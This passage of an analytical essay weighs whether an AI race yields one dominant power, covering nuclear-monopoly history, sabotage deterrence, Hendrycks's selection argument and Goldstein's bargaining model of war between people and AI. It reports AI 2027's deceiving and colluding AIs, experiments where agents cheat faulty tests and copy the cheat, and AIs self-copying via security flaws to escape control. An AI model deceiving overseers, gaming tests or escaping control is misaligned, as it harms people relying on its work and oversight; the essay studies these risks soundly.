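Theft can greatly shorten the lead. If spies copy each of the leader's models a month after it is finished, the lead is effectively one month, and the factor of 64 shrinks to 2. Rivals can also catch up legally by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff or training their own models on the answers of the leader's models. Even knowing that something works helps, because rivals can skip the alternatives. If all this halves a six-month lead, the factor falls to 8.

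Slow deployment also limits the leader's advantage. An AI may design a much better drone in an afternoon, but an army needs factories to build it and soldiers or robots trained to use it. If factory output can double only once a year, a six-month lead gives the leader 41% more output, however fast the AI improves. Hacking and persuasion don't need factories, so a leader could use the whole factor of 64 for them. A sudden victory would therefore be more likely to start with an attack on rivals' computers than with better drones.

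### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those 49 months, the United States had a weapon that no other country could match or stop. This monopoly did not even make the Soviet Union cautious. Soviet-backed communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June.

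The monopoly was weaker than it looked because the United States had so few bombs. At year's end it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, who led the new Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that none was ready for use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a bomb. Only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry one, and they would have needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet cities.

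In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effects of the planned attack, 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, assuming that every bomb reached its target. They expected it to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won. The committee did not expect the attack to make it surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

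To dominate the world, the United States would also have had to occupy the Soviet Union, but American voters wanted their soldiers home. The armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947.

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union soon. Truman rejected preventive war, and many of his officials thought it immoral to attack a recent ally without provocation. An attack might also have failed, because the United States had so few bombs.

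The government tried instead to replace the monopoly with an international agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no state could veto punishment for violations. America would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy them first and refused to give up its veto. Each side would have had to disarm, or open its territory, before it could be sure the other would comply. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

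Soviet spies had copied the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely resembled the American one and came about four years before the CIA's most likely date. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning country, but the Soviet Union had about a hundred of its own. Bostrom thinks the United States might have created a singleton by rapidly building up its arsenal and threatening to use it, so he regards its restraint partly as a choice. Judging by the stockpile figures, however, the United States probably had too few bombs to carry out such a threat for most of its four-year monopoly.

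The nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to AI in some respects. A lead in AI should be more valuable than a lead in bombs because AI can help to build its successor. It also has uses beyond destruction and threats, such as earning money, writing software and winning arguments. And a company that owns enough chips can copy a finished AI model in minutes, whereas a bomb takes months of plutonium production. Other differences should make a lead in AI less valuable. No company today is anywhere near 49 months ahead, as the United States was with the bomb. The United States also had no nuclear-armed rivals in 1945, whereas an aspiring AI hegemon would face several.

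### How close the race is

The newest models from two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so neither company has a meaningful lead by that measure.

The gap between these companies and everyone else is easier to measure in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led an index of AI progress with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo,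 was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap on hacking and other cyber tasks, which matter most for a sudden attack. Tests with public questions may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are secret. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

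By the earlier formula, these lags give the leader only a small advantage at the present pace. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates for the period since 2023, a 93-day lead lets the leader's AI complete tasks 1.6 times as long. Mozilla similarly estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. That is enough to win customers, but weapons 1.7 times as good don't enable an army to conquer the world. A 93-day lead would make the leader's AI about 10,000 times as capable only if capability doubled every week.

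Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer than these figures show. The figures also leave out how many copies of a model each side can run. A country with five times as many chips as another can run about five times as many AI workers, even if both have the same model.

America has been trying to keep that advantage. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the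 interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If so, the 93-day lag could grow quickly. Chinese companies could respond by building more of their own chips, copying more from American models or finding ways around the rule, so a few months of data won't be enough to judge how well it works.

### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how a short lead could become overwhelming. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do its research, and China steals one of its models early on. By the autumn of 2027, the Chinese project is only about two months behind. But by then AI makes OpenBrain's research about fifty times faster, so two months at that pace equal more than eight years of ordinary progress.

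The story has two endings. In the first, OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is deceiving it but carries on because it fears losing the race. The American and Chinese AIs later strike a deal, jointly build a successor and kill nearly everyone. In the second, the American government pools the companies' computing power and OpenBrain switches to safer AI. A small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling that AI, and through it most of what happens in the world. Neither ending requires an invasion, since the people who gave their AI the most authority in order to win either lose control of it or are the only ones who control it.

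The scenario depends on the fiftyfold speedup, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about twofold. At twice the normal pace, a two-month lead amounts to four months of ordinary progress, which a competitor can survive. The speedup could still grow, and *AI 2027* is right that a lead that looks harmless now might become decisive without getting any longer.

### Does a race defeat itself?

Many Americans conclude from this danger that their country has to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of that argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want to survive. It argues that these premises count against racing.

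If China's government believes that America is about to gain such an advantage, it has strong reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. America could avoid an attack only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or still expected to win. The first possibility contradicts the premises, and the second is unlikely because such a large project would be very hard to hide. The third means a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. America also gains little by racing if China can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, but if China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack.

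Even if America wins the race, it may be unable to control a machine that can defeat every other army. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because only extremely rapid progress would leave rivals no time to respond, and such progress would leave equally little time to develop methods of control. If the machine does obey, whoever gives it orders can also use it to defeat everyone else in America. A secret American project could therefore produce a dictator at home, even though supporters of racing often want to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship.

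Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice only against a rival that also races. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. So a country should hold back if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to be above 50%.

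An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so both governments will race even if they know their systems are unsafe. It calls this the "suicide region". The disagreement is partly about what governments value, because leaders who consider defeat as bad as extinction will take almost any risk to avoid it.

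The race also depends on what each government expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. But if inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, it will hold back. So their argument depends on whether each government can find out what the other is doing.

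Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe similar dangers but say more about how a war might begin. Governments can't count intelligence the way they count missiles, so each may go into a crisis believing it is the stronger. A country might not know that its rival has already hacked its weapons. Governments may hand more decisions to AI to save time, and a leader who fears a disarming strike may fire first even if no such strike is possible. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous.

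They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would deliberately attack to stop a rival's AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to bomb another over a computer program that has harmed nobody. That would probably change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended racing in 2024 by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI safe. That is true of a country that wants to do so, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the present American government shows little interest in alignment. They add that the plan assumes China would neither attack during the race nor resist afterwards. A lead of three months would also leave little time for safety work.

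Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements don't suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. America has sometimes relaxed its restrictions on chip sales, which would be strange if it were in a race for survival. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that China might be content to let America go first and follow quickly. Moonshot's decision to publish its best model fits that strategy better than it fits a secret sprint. But a government could encourage companies to publish ordinary models while it prepared something else, and Chinese leaders could start racing if they came to believe that America was. If China isn't racing, America gains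 little by hurrying and may provoke a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They expect powerful states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain total dominance through AI. They want to make this threat clear and predictable, so that no state tries to gain such dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

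A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, while a state practising AI deterrence acts before its rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes measures that start with warnings and minor disruption and escalate, if the rival continues, to physical attacks on data centres. Data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The clearest trigger for action would be a huge number of AI systems designing their successors with hardly any human involvement.

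Critics have attacked nearly every part of this, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, because America and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully automated research programme could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap, which is true at weekly doublings but not at today's pace. David Abecassis worries that such a programme might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years. If a spy agency needs a month to notice the programme and another to plan an attack, sabotage works only on the slower timeline. A new round of AI development usually takes months at present, which favours Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

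Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND object that the threat may not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well try. This objection is strong against quiet sabotage of a single training run but weaker against bombing, which would also destroy data centres that cost billions and earn money from ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay, because a country that has to protect everything has less left for research.

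Even a rival that can be stopped may misread the situation. Rehman and colleagues fear premature attacks based on bad intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold points out that outsiders can see little of a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge these dangers but blame them on the race itself. This is only partly convincing, because a public threat to sabotage certain projects makes it more important to know which projects those are. Hendrycks and Khoja do recommend inspections and regular talks to clarify the limits. With enough of both, sabotage would mainly serve to enforce an agreement, much as the threat to destroy chips does in Plan A.

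### Why a nuclear power would be hard to conquer

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence altogether. But the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in another chapter of the Perry World House collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country conquer an opponent with nuclear weapons. America can't safely invade North Korea, despite having thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, because a few surviving North Korean bombs could destroy whole cities. More economic growth or better drones would not remove that risk.

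To escape this danger, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Suppose the enemy has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% each, it is 82%, so a leader would have to accept an 18% chance of losing at least one city, with no way to test the plan beforehand.

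The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon suggests more decoys, submarines hidden in large lakes and command systems with no connection to outside networks. Generals can choose their plans by tossing coins, which no intelligence can predict without information it can't get. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Some of these measures would be extremely dangerous, and Fearon expects them to cause new arms races. But even a country without advanced AI could adopt them if it had time.

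The calculation assumes that each warhead is a separate problem. A successful attack on the command system could disable all of them together, so the outcome depends on how well the country has isolated that system. Fearon grants that an AI able to control the minds of the right people could get around any such protection, though he finds this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule out possibilities, and compare people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas trying to work out how people could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming attack is likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) sides with those who worry, and points out that military planners have considered disarming attacks for decades.

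The Institute for Law & AI concludes from this dispute that the argument for getting to advanced AI first is weaker than it seems. The winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and AI that undermines deterrence threatens international security whoever wins.

Fearon's argument doesn't apply to everyone, though. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the leader in AI might dominate many of the others unless a nuclear power defended them. A country's missiles also don't protect its citizens from their own president, or from a company that controls the AI their government depends on. The small committee in *AI 2027*, for example, could gain power over Americans without defeating a foreign army.

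### One AI or many

Some AI researchers expect a future with many powerful AIs that keep each other in check. They point out that a leader can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model still takes several months, so a project three months ahead might finish only one extra round of improvement before the others reach the same stage. The need for more chips and power stations could slow it down further.

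Rivals can also ally against the leader. Suppose the leader has a strength of 2 and each of four rivals has a strength of 1. The leader can defeat any one of them but not all four together, so they have a reason to combine. If the leader has a strength of 64, the four would lose even together. A coalition can therefore make up for a small lead, as long as its members act before the lead becomes large.

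European history is encouraging on this point, but only in the long run. Repeated coalitions stopped Louis XIV and eventually Napoleon from dominating the continent. But Napoleon defeated several coalitions first, partly because his enemies made separate peace deals with him. They needed more than a decade to win. An AI leader could also divide its opponents by offering some of them technology and money. With monthly doublings, a coalition that took a year to form would be far too late.

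If a coalition holds, being second matters much less. The runner-up loses customers but keeps its independence, and it has less reason to cut corners on safety. People could also learn from mistakes. A singleton with the wrong goals might leave no second chance, whereas many AIs of similar strength could contain one that misbehaved. This works only if defence is roughly as easy as attack. If a single AI could design a plague that the others couldn't stop, each additional AI would increase the risk of disaster.

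The same protections make it harder for a well-behaved AI to eliminate dangerous ones, so in a world with many AIs, some dangerous ones may persist indefinitely. A balance of power among AIs also wouldn't automatically include people. If the alliances consist of AIs that no longer need human help, people could be like a small country whose powerful neighbours are at peace with each other but have little reason to consult it.

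## Would competition turn machines into rivals? Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Chess programs overtook people decades ago but threaten no one, because they have no aims outside the game. More capable machines would be dangerous mainly if their aims conflicted with people's, because the two sides would then have to bargain or fight. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will produce machines with conflicting aims even if no developer intends it. Natural selection works too slowly in people to help them keep up, but he thinks it could shape AI very quickly.

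### Selection without genes

Natural selection does not require biology. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all of them:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI and adapt it to suit them.
2. Inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, code and training data, and one AI can imitate another.
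3. Differential success: some variants spread more than others. Companies copy AI systems that sell and drop those that don't.

These conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish ones, meaning traits that lead an AI to spread its own information at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require ill will. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this way, and so is an AI that takes over someone's job.

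Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will probably earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is. Companies and armies will also hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Programmers could inspect the rules Deep Blue used to play chess. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves and perform better, but even their developers don't fully understand them.

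Evolution also produces cooperation, but mostly between relatives or between animals that can repay favours. Hendrycks points out that people are more closely related to cows than to any machine. People may also have little to offer a far more capable AI in return for its help.

### Hundreds of thousands of years in a few hours

Hendrycks estimates that computer chips run at least a million times as fast as neurons, which would give an AI the equivalent of 11 days to think about each second of a conversation. This exaggerates the difference, because a language model needs billions of operations to produce one word. His stronger point is that AI reproduces far faster than people do.

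Hendrycks also claims that an AI could adapt in hours as much as biological evolution does in hundreds of thousands of years. There are about 7,100 human generations in 200,000 years. To fit that many rounds of selection into ten hours, each would have to take about five seconds.

The effect of shorter rounds is easy to calculate. Suppose 1% of AI systems have some trait, and users copy these systems 10% more often than the others in each round. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it then grows by 10% per round, and the trait reaches 99% after

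ln(99 × 99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96 rounds.

| Length of a round | Time for the trait to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 28 years (a human generation) | about 2,700 years |
| 6 months | 48 years |
| 1 week | less than 2 years |
| 1 minute | about an hour and a half |

As Ord noted, rounds can be very short for the software around a model, but not for the model itself. Finding out which AI is successful also takes time. If companies judge their AI by quarterly profits, 96 rounds take 24 years, however fast the AI thinks.

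However, AI can achieve much more in each round. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. For example, AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in three days by learning, with no selection among rival programs. So Hendrycks's claim is plausible for narrow skills and for the software around a model, but not yet for a leading model as a whole. And if much of the speed comes from design, the comparison with nature is weaker, because a designer can reject selfish traits.

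### Dogs, cats and airlines

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dogs do too. Most dogs are gentle because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever multiplies fastest becomes more common. Under guided selection, the traits that spread depend on what the breeder wants. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 outbred its rivals.

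Blind and guided selection are two ends of a scale. House cats are somewhere in between, since people feed them but most cats choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control of its reproduction goes feral, and blind selection resumes. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be very dangerous if it went feral in this sense.

They don't think competition between companies makes selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on it. In an essay also called *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry applies the same reasoning to armies, arguing that a government may want killer robots but not ones that kill their makers.

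Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that breeders are not really free to choose traits, because a company that removes a profitable trait will lose to one that keeps it. This argument is most convincing when the harm falls on people other than the company's customers. An airline has a commercial reason to prevent crashes because its customers are on board, but a company whose AI deceives regulators can profit while others suffer the harm.

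Such an AI would still be working for its owner, though. Competition for customers gives companies a reason to build AIs that serve them ruthlessly, which can do plenty of harm, but Hendrycks needs a further step to show that these AIs would become rivals. The most plausible step is that companies come to depend on them. A company will hesitate to switch off an AI that runs its accounts and factories, even if the AI behaves badly, so AIs that are hard to remove will last longer, although nobody chose them for that reason.

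An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to want to hide them, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer for an AI that plots against its developers, but it doesn't cover flattery, because a habit of telling testers what they want to hear can spread without any motive.

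### What could make selection less guided

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), call the two ends of the scale "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, and fear that AI is moving towards the second. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents have successors. But people choose the tests only once, and the system then applies them to every generation, so traits that the tests don't measure can change without anyone intending it.

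Selection might still be guided even if AI also took over choosing the tests. Boudry and Friederich expect a self-improving AI to plan its successors rather than leave them to chance. That would help people only if the AI's aims were already compatible with theirs.

Buyers who reward one result and ignore the rest can have a similar effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty AI agents that solved arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

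In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. When the program replaced agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, so rewording alone did not cause the fall.

In the second market, agents that used more tokens were usually more accurate, so charging for tokens drove out the accurate ones, even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they can't have been scheming. Safety checks also take time and tokens, and a market that ignored safety might eliminate them in the same way. This is only an analogy so far, since the experiment tested only arithmetic.

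Even careful buyers can judge an AI only by its behaviour. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues warn that tests will miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an AI fails once in 10,000 uses, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use the AI a million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily.

Selection would become much less guided if AI systems copied themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI copied itself without explicit instructions, and others in which it exploited security flaws to do so. If such copies spread beyond human control, attempts to delete them would spare the ones that hid best, much as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point, but he expects a long contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus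 software, with obedient AI helping to find the escaped copies.

Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can modify them and pass them on. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. He may be right about the average model, but one dangerous type could be enough if it copied itself.

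For now, most AI is near the guided end of the scale, since companies still decide which models to train and release. Rana and Singh (*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, 2026) want regulators to be able to measure when a system has moved too far from that end. They propose examining the whole system around a model as well as the model. This makes sense because the agents in the simulated markets changed a great deal while the model stayed the same.

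### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents often work in teams and read one another's work, so a trait can also spread by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault.

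When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the example's effect, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its teammates to cheat anyway. In a better-controlled experiment, Vaid planted cheats in the record, and a single accepted one raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

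The starting rate was high partly because agents knew how the system accepted work. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Rejecting cheats had limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

These results support Hendrycks's view that inheritance doesn't require reproduction. The models' parameters never changed, but behaviour passed from one agent to another through the record. Agents also copied the same cheat more often when the system had accepted it than when the system had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater and left all work unlabelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

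However, agents didn't reliably pass on the habit of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Selection needs many generations to build up a complex trait, and a habit that fades this quickly won't last that long unless shared records or later training preserve it.

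Honest agents could also slow the spread. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

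None of this is evidence of a drive for power. It looks more like conformity, since the agents could gain nothing beyond a passed test and often wrote in their reasoning that the team's records showed the approach was acceptable. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. If so, the result supports Boudry and Friederich, because developers can breed out a bad trait, at least one they know how to look for.

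To test whether competition produces a drive for power, researchers would have to let agents keep what they gain, such as money or computing power, and let the most successful ones multiply over many generations. Pilgrim and colleagues already did much of this in their markets, but their agents could only answer questions and so had no way to take anything from one another or from people.

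## Can people and machines bargain? Goldstein's model of war

Competition may give machines aims that conflict with people's, but conflicting aims don't have to lead to violence. Countries often disagree but rarely go to war. War destroys lives, money and equipment, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on roughly the division that a war would have produced. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, concludes that the common obstacles to such agreements would be unusually large between people and AI.

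Goldstein considers AI systems that have aims conflicting with people's, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. They wouldn't need a government to fight a war. He imagines AI workers starting with strikes, then pooling their money and eventually paying for their own protection. Even poorly coordinated systems might manage a guerrilla war inside a weak state.

### Why opponents usually make a deal

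The theory behind Goldstein's argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

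In general, suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, measured as fractions of the prize. Then both sides prefer a peaceful share x for A to war if

p − a < x < p + b

As long as war costs something, some values of x satisfy this. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to include why they missed a deal both would have preferred. Fearon's two main answers are private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems.

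### When both sides expect to win

Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize by fighting. The machines think they have a 70% chance of winning, while people put their own chance at 80%. The machines won't accept less than 0.5 and people won't accept less than 0.6, so their demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize. If the estimates were 60% and 70%, the demands would be 0.4 and 0.5, and a deal would still be possible. A little overconfidence therefore doesn't rule out a deal, because both sides want to avoid the losses of war. In this example, a deal becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

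The two sides could try to compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff to get better terms. A side can also lose an advantage by revealing it. If an AI proved its strength by describing the security flaw it planned to exploit, engineers would fix the flaw.

Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win a war between people and AI. Benchmark scores don't show who would win, and there has been no such war to learn from. The two sides might fight over computer networks instead of territory, and biological weapons wouldn't damage a data centre. Some human leaders may also see AI as just a tool and be certain they would win. He recommends better tests of military abilities, war games, and more research into how AI systems work internally. These would help reduce disagreement, but accurate information can't prevent a war caused by a commitment problem. It might even make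 war come earlier, by showing people how soon they will be the weaker side.

### A promise the machines couldn't keep

Suppose people and machines are dividing a resource worth 1, such as the world's electricity, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. The machines' chance of winning a war is 0.3 today but will soon be 0.9, and both sides know it.

| | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
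| Machines' chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| What war is worth to the machines | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| What war is worth to people | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Most that people can get from a bargain the machines would keep | 0.9 | 0.3 |

People can expect 0.5 if they fight now. If they wait, the machines will be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so they won't keep any bargain that leaves people more than 0.3. People therefore do better by attacking at once.

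Both sides would do better with a lasting bargain than with this war. The machines could promise to leave people 0.6 permanently, which is more than the 0.5 people expect from war. The machines would keep 0.4, far more than the 0.1 that war would bring them today. But after the shift they could get 0.7 by fighting, and would no longer settle for 0.4. People can foresee this, so they won't believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later can't credibly promise now to keep a bargain.

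Neither side has to be hostile or mistaken for this to happen. Fearon argues that a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914, for instance, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to stay out of the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts it would have caused the war by itself.

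In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) derived a general condition for such failures. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more between rounds than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, the shift is 0.6 and the saving is 0.4.

### What slower change would do

The example assumes that the shift comes too soon for people to gain anything beforehand. To see how speed matters, suppose instead that the resource yields 1 a year for 35 years, that the machines' chance of winning rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, and that in a war each side would lose 0.2 of the total yield still to come. If people fight at the start, they can expect half of the total, or 17.5. The machines' best possible peace offer gives people everything during the rise and 0.3 a year afterwards.

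| Length of the rise | Most that people can get by keeping the peace | What people get by fighting at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 + 33 × 0.3 = 11.9 | 17.5 |
| 10 years | 10 + 25 × 0.3 = 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 15 years | 15 + 20 × 0.3 = 21 | 17.5 |

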